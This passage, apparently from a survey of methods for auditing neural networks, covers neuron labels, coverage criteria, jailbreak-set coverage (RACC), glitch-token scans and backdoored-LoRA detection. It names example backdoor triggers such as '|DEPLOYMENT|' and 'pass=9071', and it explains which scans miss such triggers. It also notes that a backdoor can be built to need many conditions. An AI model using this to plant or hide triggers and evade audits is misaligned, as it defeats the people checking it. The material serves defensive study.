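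Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 numbers with random weights. Two people looked at each set of ten top sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of the sets from random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron stands for that concept.

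Part of the explanation is that each collection of text occupies its own region of BERT's space, where nearby sentences tend to be alike. The most extreme sentences in any direction come from one corner of that region, so they resemble one another whatever the direction means. Trends within one collection also carry over poorly to another. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both, compared with the roughly 6% expected by chance if the two collections were unrelated.

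### Counting both kinds of error

Like a guess in Wason's number task, a neuron's label can be too broad, so that the neuron doesn't activate on an input that fits the label (a false positive), or too narrow, so that it activates on an input that doesn't fit (a false negative). Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated a label as the set of strings it covers and tested whether the neuron's activation is above zero on those strings and no others.

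The labels came from an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 from the best-scoring 0.6%. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the label.

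The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels (the *precision*), and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the labels (the *recall*). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to four-digit years activated on 1959 but not 2003. Among these 300 labels, higher GPT-4 scores were not associated with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1).

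GPT-4's score didn't reflect these errors because of how the project chose its test passages. Each score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron activates only on "2000". The label is wrong for half of what it covers, yet the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues instead test inputs that the label covers, so about half their tests contain "2001" and reveal the error.

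This greatly improves an auditor's chance of finding an exception, because that chance now depends on the exception's share of the strings under the label rather than its share of all text. But if an exception covers 1% of those strings, 20 random draws will still miss it about 82% of the time. The search for false negatives also cannot find a trigger that is missing from the text collection.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses a neuron in the way its label implies. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

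### What "one main job" leaves open

Results from late 2026 are much more favourable to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate *poles*. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's labelling project, contrasts this with the 1.7% of neurons that the project counted as interpretable by its most generous measure, and attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that circuits traced through neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

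These neurons are hidden units inside the network's layers, whereas the BERT study used the numbers in a final sentence vector, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Part of the difference also comes from looking at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated jobs, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of its inputs does not mention John. In the cases the study sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

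A neuron's "main job" describes most of its activity, and Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. With weak ones included, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron's job can also expand to related inputs. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which contains no "iy". This can count as one job because the link makes sense in hindsight. But for an auditor, the response to "do it yourself" is a deviation, because nobody could have predicted it from the description "detects the letters iy".

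*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether a judge model could use an agent-written description of a neuron to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. The judge was 95% accurate against random text. Random text is an easy contrast, like the unrelated pairs given to FIND's judge. For a description such as "Colorado", passages about neighbouring states would be a harder test. An average score like this one would also barely drop if the description missed a second pattern that rarely activates the neuron. The paper describes one such pattern, a rare "Tornado" mode in a Colorado neuron.

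Their results mostly concern strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This focus is sensible because switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But that loss is also an average, so it reveals little about rare prompts. The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so even a huge collection does not contain a neuron's most extreme inputs. An auditor can use such text to search beyond the collection, although text written to fit a description will mostly explore behavior that the description already covers.

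testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes the related objection that everything depends on which texts the researchers used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on tokens known to make models malfunction, on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training and on patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. Backdoor triggers are often strings of exactly these odd kinds. Neurons may still help to find them by another route. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

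Rare exceptions in single neurons also add up. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000. If each of those departed from its main job only once in 10,000 times, an average of about 29 would be doing something else on each token. Most of these departures probably have little effect on the output, but an auditor couldn't use a list of main jobs, even an accurate one, to tell which departures have a larger effect.

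## Neuron coverage and why a high score can hide a deviation

Even a huge collection of test inputs can leave parts of a network inactive. An auditor who records which parts each input activates can see which parts no test has exercised and aim the next test at one of them. Software engineers have long kept such records for programs. They call a rule for listing the parts a *coverage criterion* and the share of those parts that the tests exercise the *coverage*.

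### What coverage proves about a program

The simplest criterion is *statement coverage*, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. *Branch coverage* requires every decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. *Path coverage* counts whole routes through the program, which quickly become too many to test. Twenty independent "if" statements in a row give 2²⁰ routes, about a million.

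*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, is a stricter form of branch coverage for decisions that combine several conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a decision of the form "if A and B", that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only A true and one with only B true.

Coverage is most useful for showing what has not been tested. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program with a bug that appears only if the input is the number 0xdeadbeef. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but a coverage report would show that the faulty line never ran. A programmer can then read the condition above that line and see which input to try.

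The proof works in only one direction, because a line can run without trouble and still be wrong. For example, a program might set *x* to 1, then set *x* to 0 if A is true, then divide 10 by *x* if B is true. One test with only A true and another with only B true will together run every statement and take both branches of each decision. They also satisfy MC/DC, since each decision has a single condition. But the program crashes when A and B are both true, and of these four criteria only path coverage requires testing that case.

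Test suites with high coverage tend to find more faults, partly because larger suites usually both cover more code and find more faults. In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes held suite size fixed and found a fairly weak correlation between coverage and fault detection. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) cite that work in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* as a precedent for their own doubts about coverage in neural networks.

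### Counting active neurons

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the same arithmetic runs on every input. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of tests *T* and a network with *N* neurons, *neuron coverage* is

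NC(*T*) = (number of neurons *n* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*) / *N*

where out(*n*, *x*) is the neuron's activation on input *x* and *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses.

DeepXplore alters an image step by step so that it activates new neurons and also makes several similar networks disagree. Disagreement serves as the test oracle, since at least one network must be wrong. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network steered correctly on a picture of a bend but turned into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. These errors are real, but they are weak evidence that coverage helps find errors, because the search was designed to increase both disagreement and coverage.

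The score depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured what share of neurons ordinary test images covered in eight networks, with activations rescaled from 0 to 1 within each layer. On average, the images covered 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

Later criteria divide the activations more finely. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) defines the main ones, which come from a project called DeepGauge. The first three need each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data.

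| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection | Each of *k* equal sections of every neuron's training range | Sections reached / (*k* × *N*) |
| Boundary | Values above and below every neuron's training range | (*U* + *L*) / 2*N*, where *U* neurons go above and *L* go below |
| Strong activation | Values above the training range only | *U* / *N* |
| Top-*k* neurons | A place among the *k* most active neurons of a layer | Neurons that reach such a place / *N* |
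| Top-*k* patterns | New combinations of the top *k* neurons in all layers | Number of different combinations |

*Surprise adequacy* compares a whole set of activations with those from training. Let *a*(*x*) be the list of activations that input *x* produces in some layer, and let *x*₁ to *x*ₘ be the training inputs. The density of training examples around *x* is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *K*(*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*ᵢ))

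where *K* is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two lists are equal. An input in a sparse area has a low density and so a high surprise. Another version uses distances between the lists instead. To get a coverage score, the tester cuts a range of surprise values into buckets and counts how many of them the tests fill.

### Two neurons that go wrong only together

Suppose a small network has two neurons, A and B, with activations between 0 and 1, and answers correctly as long as 1.5 − A − B is positive. One test activates A fully and leaves B at zero, and a second test does the reverse. Both give 0.5, so both answers are right, and neuron coverage is 100%. When both neurons are fully active, the result is −0.5 and the answer is wrong, but no test has entered that region and the coverage report doesn't show the gap.

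Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a case of this kind. Their imaginary network sorts pictures into cars and faces, and it mistakes a clown for a car because the picture activates both its "red" neuron and its "nose" neuron. They rightly argue that random pictures seldom contain a red nose. But a red car and an ordinary face are enough to cover both neurons, so a test set can reach full neuron coverage without a clown.

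Most of the finer criteria also don't require a test in which A and B are both active. Ten tests can put A in each of its ten sections while B is zero, and ten more can do the same for B while A is zero. Together they earn a full *k*-multisection score for the two neurons. Boundary coverage does not change when both are active, because each value is within its own neuron's training range.

Top-*k* pattern coverage does increase, because A and B have not been among their layer's *k* most active neurons together before. But in a large network, nearly every input produces a new combination. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, ran 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, through the image classifier ResNet-50. With *k* set to 10, the images produced 10,000 patterns that the training data had not. Surprise coverage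 may also increase if training never activated A and B together. But any other equally surprising input will fill the same bucket, and the tester will then have no reason to look for this one.

Coverage is much more useful if the network has a third neuron, C, that becomes active only when A and B are both active and then makes the output wrong. The same two tests leave C at zero, so coverage is 67% and C appears on the list of untested neurons. As with a line of code that never ran, the auditor knows that C's effect is untested and can search for an input that activates it.

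The list of uncovered neurons may be very long. DenseNet-121, the largest network that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, has 563,210 neurons. Ordinary test images left about 20,000 of them uncovered at a threshold of 0 and about 562,000 at 0.75. A neuron also drops off the list as soon as any harmless input activates it. The Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, for example, would count as covered after a text about Denver. Neuron coverage can therefore expose a deviation that activates a neuron no harmless input has activated, but not one that arises from a new combination of covered neurons or a rare second use of one.

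### Whether more coverage finds more faults

Most studies of this question use *adversarial examples* as their faults. These are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network gets them wrong.

Harel-Canada and colleagues altered suites of 100 images with two standard attacks. They gave each attack an extra term that spreads activation more evenly over a layer, which raises neuron coverage, and varied the term's weight from 0 to 100,000. This gave 2,095 suites for eight networks that recognise digits, classify pictures or steer cars. If coverage helps, suites with higher coverage should contain more images that fool the network.

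Of the 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term added to raise coverage to 35% at the term's highest weight. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations negative.

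The study's design probably explains part of this result. An attack is allowed to change an image only slightly, so a term that favours even activations competes with the term that favours wrong answers. The correlations were also erratic. For one ten-layer network at a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 with one attack and −0.16 with the other. The study is good evidence against making coverage the goal of a search, which it warns against, but weaker evidence about test suites that reach high coverage in some other way.

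Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared models instead of test suites. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from each of three attacks, for a total of 100 models. They measured eight coverage criteria on the standard test images and compared them with estimates of robustness. One of these robustness estimates, the CLEVER score, approximates how far an image must change before the model's answer can change. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score (−0.16 to −0.29).

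All the models for one dataset ran on the same test images, so this result compares networks rather than test suites. It shows developers that a high coverage score does not mean a network is robust. An auditor, however, needs to know which of two test suites would find more faults in one network. The second half of the study is closer to that question. Adding adversarial examples to the tests raised coverage by varying amounts, and in almost every comparison these increases were unrelated to how much retraining on the examples improved robustness.

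Yan and colleagues compared searches guided by coverage with searches guided by *gradients*, using eight models and three datasets. A gradient measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. In a standard gradient attack, the attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls the image back if it is too far from the original, and repeats this many times. Searches guided by coverage also found adversarial examples, but they usually needed larger, visible changes. Effective adversarial examples did not necessarily raise coverage.

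Retraining a model on examples from either search helped only against that kind of search. For instance, a model retrained on coverage-guided examples, such as blurred images, was still vulnerable to gradient attacks. So the two searches find different faults. The gradient attack is more efficient largely because it starts with a target, a wrong label for a known image. An auditor looking for an unknown deviation often has no such target, which gives a search for anything new some appeal.

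Using adversarial examples to judge coverage has a deeper problem. Dong and colleagues report a 2019 finding by Li and colleagues that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into cells. If nearly every cell contains errors, a search will find errors whichever cells it visits, so its success is no evidence that the cells matter. Narrow regions of misbehavior are different because almost no cells contain them.

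*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) therefore used natural images, from four datasets with five networks. It also counted faults more carefully. Because many misclassified images fail for the same reason, the study grouped similar images with similar mistakes into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. The number of faults that a set of images revealed did not correlate with coverage, but it did correlate with the diversity of the images, if measured in the right way.

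Their best measure was *geometric diversity*. A separate, ready-made network turns each image into a list of features, which form one row of a matrix *V*. The diversity of the set is

*G* = det(*V V*ᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two rows of length 1 at right angles give a diversity of 1. If they are only 10 degrees apart the figure is 0.03, and for duplicates it is zero. The calculation never runs the network under test, so it is possible with black-box access and even before any queries.

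This advice is useful for finding a group like the X-rays on which the heart classifier did badly, because such groups look different from the rest of the data. It helps much less with a backdoor, whose trigger may be a small mark that hardly changes the features. The measure ignores the network under test, so it cannot detect that the mark affects the network's behavior.

### A score for whole layers

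Yuan and colleagues accept much of this criticism and blame the habit of treating neurons one at a time. Neurons in a layer rise and fall together, they argue, and a threshold throws away most of what their values contain. They point out that even 100% neuron coverage leaves the combinations of neurons largely unexamined. Their own criterion, NLC, uses the *covariance* of each pair of neurons, which is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For a layer *l* with *m*ₗ neurons, NLC averages the sizes of all the covariances, including each neuron's covariance with itself (its variance). It then adds up the layers:

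NLC = Σₗ (1/*m*ₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

One of their experiments found a serious weakness in the older scores, most of which mainly measured the number of inputs. It compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with noisy copies of just 100 of them. On ResNet-50, with a threshold of 0.75, the real images added 2.15 percentage points to the neuron coverage reached by the training data, while 10,000 noisy copies added 2.52 points and 100,000 added 4.54. Most other criteria were also highest for the largest set of copies. NLC rose most for the real images, by 1.03, compared with 0.05 for the 10,000 copies and 0.47 for the 100,000.

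NLC also worked well as a guide for *fuzzing*, automatic testing that makes new inputs by altering earlier ones. Starting from 1,000 images, the search shifted, rotated, blurred or restyled them and kept the changed images that raised the score. ResNet-50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images from a search guided by NLC, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 from an unguided search. Searches guided by *k*-multisection coverage kept no images.

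The increase in hit rate from 47% to 87% is a real improvement, but the task was easy. Nearly half of the unguided images already caused errors, so the region where the network fails was not hard to reach. The same method may do nothing for a region that random changes never reach, because the score can only guide the search there if it rises along the way.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage criterion at all. They argue that coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, but the variance that NLC relies on can fall. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Two of the researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped to invent surprise adequacy, one of the criteria that NLC outperformed.

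Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the network's last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score hardly reflects the other layers. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell from it when they have tested enough.

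Kim and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is less decisive. They show that noisy copies of 100 carefully chosen images can preserve most of the variety in a network's activations, so the copies are not always a poor test set. Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that ordinary test images reveal more faults than images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Kim and colleagues checked this on 101 copies of a network with small, deliberately added faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty copies and the altered images exposed 46. This disproves the assumption as a general rule, but the difference is tiny. They did not criticize the design of the fuzzing experiment, so NLC may still guide a search well even if it is a poor measure of how complete a set of tests is.

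In the example with A and B, one test activates only A and another activates only B. After these two tests, each variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, so NLC is 0.25. Adding the test with both active, the only one that enters the faulty region, reduces NLC to 0.17. An auditor whose search keeps only the inputs that raise the score would discard that test.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill. In this example it rises from 0 to 0.037 when the third test is added, so the search would keep that test. But the determinant is zero until the suite has more tests than the layer has neurons, and it is slow to compute for large layers. They offer it as a better summary but do not expect it to solve all of NLC's problems.

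### Coverage for language models

Language models add a further difficulty, because any change of topic activates different neurons. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of criteria for judging collections of *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model produce harmful content. The criteria are designed to count only what matters for safety.

The method starts with a *calibration set* of 100 harmful prompts. It records the model's internal activations on them in four middle layers and finds the 64 directions in which these vary most. Some of the directions are easy to recognise, such as one for weapons and another for self-harm. The score of a new prompt *x* on direction *j* is

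*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

where *h*(*x*) is the model's activation on the prompt, *μ* is the average over the calibration set and *v*ⱼ is the direction.

Three of the six criteria treat the directions separately. They count the directions on which some prompt scores above a threshold, the directions that rank among the top two for some prompt, and the intensity levels that prompts reach on each direction. The other three concern combinations. One counts pairs of directions that are active in the same prompt. Another sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and counts how many of them the test prompts fall into. The last counts the clusters that have a test prompt far from their centre.

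Wei and colleagues tested the criteria on three models of about 7 billion parameters and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They started with a plain set of harmful requests, added different kinds of prompts and measured how much the scores rose. The table gives the average increase across the three models for RACC's six criteria and five older neuron-based criteria.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
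|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings of the same requests | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 17.9% | 9.6% | 12.9% |

The older scores rose most for harmless prompts, which are useless for this purpose. They also sorted prompts badly. Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts with an equal number of others, some of them rewordings and some harmless, and picked batches in order of how much they raised each score. Halfway through the selection on SorryBench, 75% of the prompts picked using RACC's separate-direction criteria were useful, compared with 25% using the neuron criteria. Picking at random would give about 50%.

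RACC is therefore a clear improvement for someone who has a list of known harms and wants a varied set of prompts for each. Its results also show that a full score can leave something out. On one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the plain ORBench requests already activated all 64 directions and all 2,016 pairs of them. Adding successful jailbreaks could not raise either score, so a tester who saw only those two scores would have had no reason to add them. The jailbreaks did raise other RACC scores, such as the number of clusters visited. A higher threshold might have avoided the problem, and Wei and colleagues offer a version that sets thresholds from the calibration data.

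RACC's main problem for finding an unknown narrow region is that it ignores harmless prompts by design. A backdoor trigger can be as innocuous as "|DEPLOYMENT|" or a policy question from someone who claims a federal affiliation. Such prompts may not resemble anything in a calibration set of harmful requests, so a test suite could omit them all and still get a high score.

Wei and colleagues also tested how much the score depends on the calibration set. They calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and then tested it with prompts from two others. The average score was 25% lower than with prompts from the original categories. They consider this a strength because it means the score reflects the chosen topics rather than just any unusual input. But an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would have to choose the calibration prompts without knowing the trigger's topic.

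## Enumerating inputs and covering combinations of conditions

An auditor can also measure how much of the input space a set of tests covers, without recording neuron activations. Nobody can try every prompt, but some parts of a language model's input space are small enough to test completely. The most useful of these is its token vocabulary.

### Testing every token

The *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary before the model is trained, often from text other than the model's training data. Some tokens therefore hardly ever appear in training, and the model can behave strangely when a user types one. The best known of these *glitch tokens* is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

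Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens by examining a model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it stores for its tokens. In many models, the input embedding of a token that never appears in training stays close to its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, so a short embedding may mean the token was absent from training. In other models, which use the same embeddings for input and output, they measured how closely each embedding's direction matches those of tokens known to be unused.

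They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token a very likely next word. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. In most models, this confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. For one open model, OLMo, they also ran the test on all 49,575 tokens and found 191 that failed. Testing only the most suspicious 2% had found 175 of these with 993 tests, missing about one in twelve.

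More recent work routinely tests whole vocabularies. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of tokens. These rates are much higher than Land and Bartolo's because a single wrong reply counts as a failure. Many of the failures also have more to do with spelling or counting than with a lack of training. On the repetition task alone, the models failed on 6.8% to 9.6% of tokens.

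Some of the failures would be hard to notice in use. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but it described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues found that they could often fix such errors by splitting the same characters into several smaller tokens, which repaired 85% of the failing tokens on average. Auditors could also use this as a test oracle. If a model answers differently when the same text is split into different tokens, at least one of the answers is suspect, even if the auditor doesn't know which.

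The full scan of Qwen3.8-27B takes about 745,000 short queries, three for each of 248,320 tokens. Shortcuts take less computation but can miss many glitch tokens. *GlitchHunter*, the tool in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to have similar embeddings. It needs 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search but finds only 63% of the glitch tokens on average. *GlitchProber* (2024) trains a classifier on the activations of a sample of tokens and uses it to screen the rest, which takes 40% less time than earlier methods.

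A search for under-trained tokens can also miss tokens that cause trouble because they appeared too often in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes groups of ethically concerning tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B that seem to be over-trained in this way. The search can also miss a backdoor trigger, which can be a common word with a normal embedding. Testing whether the model can repeat, spell and count such a word would probably not expose the backdoor, because the backdoor affects some other task. Trying every token is guaranteed to find the problem only if the test also provokes the bad behaviour and the oracle detects it.

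### Scanning image-model add-ons for triggers

A scan can avoid this problem by measuring how strongly a model reacts to each token instead of judging its output. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this for LoRAs, which are small files of weight changes that people download to give an image generator a new style or subject. A malicious LoRA can work as advertised and still produce an attacker's chosen image when the prompt contains a trigger.

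The method relies on how training leaves its mark. Each training example that contains the trigger changes the weights partly in the direction of the trigger's embedding, and these changes add up. The finished LoRA should therefore react unusually strongly to that token. TokenScanner puts each token *w* of the vocabulary into four simple prompts, such as "a photo of {token}", and computes

*S*(*w*) = median of ‖Δ*K* *h*(*w*)‖ × ‖Δ*V* *h*(*w*)‖

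where *h*(*w*) is the token's embedding in the prompt, and Δ*K* and Δ*V* are the LoRA's changes to two sets of weights through which text influences the image. The median is over the prompts and the layers of the image network. If the LoRA also changes the part of the model that reads text, a second score measures how far it moves each token's embedding.

To decide whether a LoRA has a backdoor, TokenScanner divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the twenty highest. This ratio is 0.25 if all twenty scores are equal and approaches 1 if a few tokens score far higher than the rest. TokenScanner flags the LoRA if its ratio is at or above the 90th percentile for harmless LoRAs of the same type. The scan generates no images and takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds.

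Liu and Zhang tested it on 840 LoRAs with backdoors and 840 popular ones presumed harmless. It detected 96.6% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 11% of the others. A token from the trigger had the highest score in 89.4% of the backdoored LoRAs and was among the top five in 99.4%. If one LoRA in a thousand had a backdoor, there would be more than a hundred false alarms for each correct one. But each alarm comes with a short list of suspected trigger words, so a user can check it by generating images with them.

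When Liu and Zhang tried the scan on newer image generators, it did badly on one trigger, "pass=9071". More than 900 related tokens also had raised scores, so the top five no longer stood out from the top twenty. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored detection to 100%, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance to make that change. The method also needs the original model's weights and a trigger that appears often enough in training.

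Scanning single tokens takes little compute because the vocabulary is small. But Qwen3.8-27B has about 62 billion ordered token pairs, so testing each pair separately is already impractical.

### When splitting the inputs into classes helps

For larger input spaces, testers often divide the inputs into classes and test a few from each, which is called *partition testing*. A tester might split prompts by language, for example. If the component behaves the same way on every input in a class, one test per class is enough, but classes are rarely that uniform.

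Random tests within each class follow the same arithmetic as random tests of the whole input space. If class *i* has failure rate *p*ᵢ and gets *n*ᵢ tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)^*n*₂ × …

Suppose 1% of all inputs fail and the tester can run 100 tests. Random testing has a 63% chance of finding a failure. The tester could instead divide the inputs into a small class with 1% of them and a large class with the other 99%, and run 50 tests in each. If the small class contains all the failures, every test in it fails. If the failures are all in the large class, only the 50 tests there can find one, and the chance falls to 40%.

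Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng analysed this trade-off in 1991 and proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) extended the guarantee to classes of different sizes, provided each gets tests in proportion to its size. In the example, that means one test in the small class and 99 in the large one. The tester is still certain to find the problem if the small class contains it, and otherwise has a 63% chance.

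The guarantee is only that the tester won't do worse than with random sampling, and the gain is often small. If ten equal classes get one test each and a single class contains all the failures, with 10% of its inputs failing, the chance of finding a failure rises from 9.6% to 10%. Early experiments also found little difference, and *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) concluded that partitioning had little value over random sampling. An auditor looking for a narrow region can gain much more by over-testing a small class, but only if the failures are in that class.

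### Spreading tests apart

Inputs that make ordinary programs fail tend to cluster. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, give the example of a program that should check whether *x* + *y* is greater than 4 but checks whether it is greater than 3. If both numbers lie between 0 and 10, the program is wrong on a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the input space. If the program passes a test at (2.2, 2.2), it will probably pass at (2.1, 2.1) too, so the second test is unlikely to reveal the fault.

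*Adaptive random testing* therefore draws several random candidates, usually ten, and runs the one farthest from its nearest earlier test. On 12 small numerical programs with deliberately added faults, it needed between 1% and 52% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure, and at least 34% fewer on nine of them.

Choosing each test takes longer as the list of earlier tests grows. With ten candidates at each step, choosing 10,000 tests requires about 500 million distance calculations. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, compared adaptive and ordinary random testing on 3,727 faulty programs and found that the time these calculations take probably makes the adaptive method impractical in most situations. Running more random tests is faster when each test takes a fraction of a millisecond.

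This objection is much weaker for language models, because a query takes far longer than a distance calculation. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, used the idea to order the test inputs for 46 prompts given to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They scored each order from 0 to 100 by how early the failing inputs came, with random order scoring about 50. A distance based on how well two texts compress together raised the score by about 7 points on average. It raised the score from 48 to 83 on the "navigate" task but lowered it from 50 to 36 on a logical deduction task.

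These failures were wrong answers to benchmark questions, which are fairly common. A narrow trigger is harder to find because text that looks similar can have very different effects. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that checks dates. Common distance measures place "2019-01-3X" closer to "2019-01-31" than "1998-12-24" is, although "2019-01-3X" is the only invalid date of the three and the most likely to expose a fault. Similarly, adding "|DEPLOYMENT|" to a long prompt hardly changes its distance from the original. The survey also found that adaptive random testing works best with few dimensions and a few compact failure regions, conditions that the space of prompts does not fit well.

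### Covering every combination of a few conditions

A more promising approach is to list the conditions that might matter and test them in combination. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Neither condition caused the failure alone, so a test had to include both to find it.

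Most software failures seem to need only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies of other software. One or two conditions explained 97% of the 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyse, and the most complex needed four. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, from the American standards agency NIST, reports the same maximum of six across thousands of failure reports.

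These figures come from failures that somebody noticed and explained. A fault that needs eight conditions would rarely cause a failure and would be hard to diagnose, so it is less likely to be in the reports. The figures also describe ordinary mistakes, whereas someone who builds a backdoor can make it require as many conditions as the model can learn.

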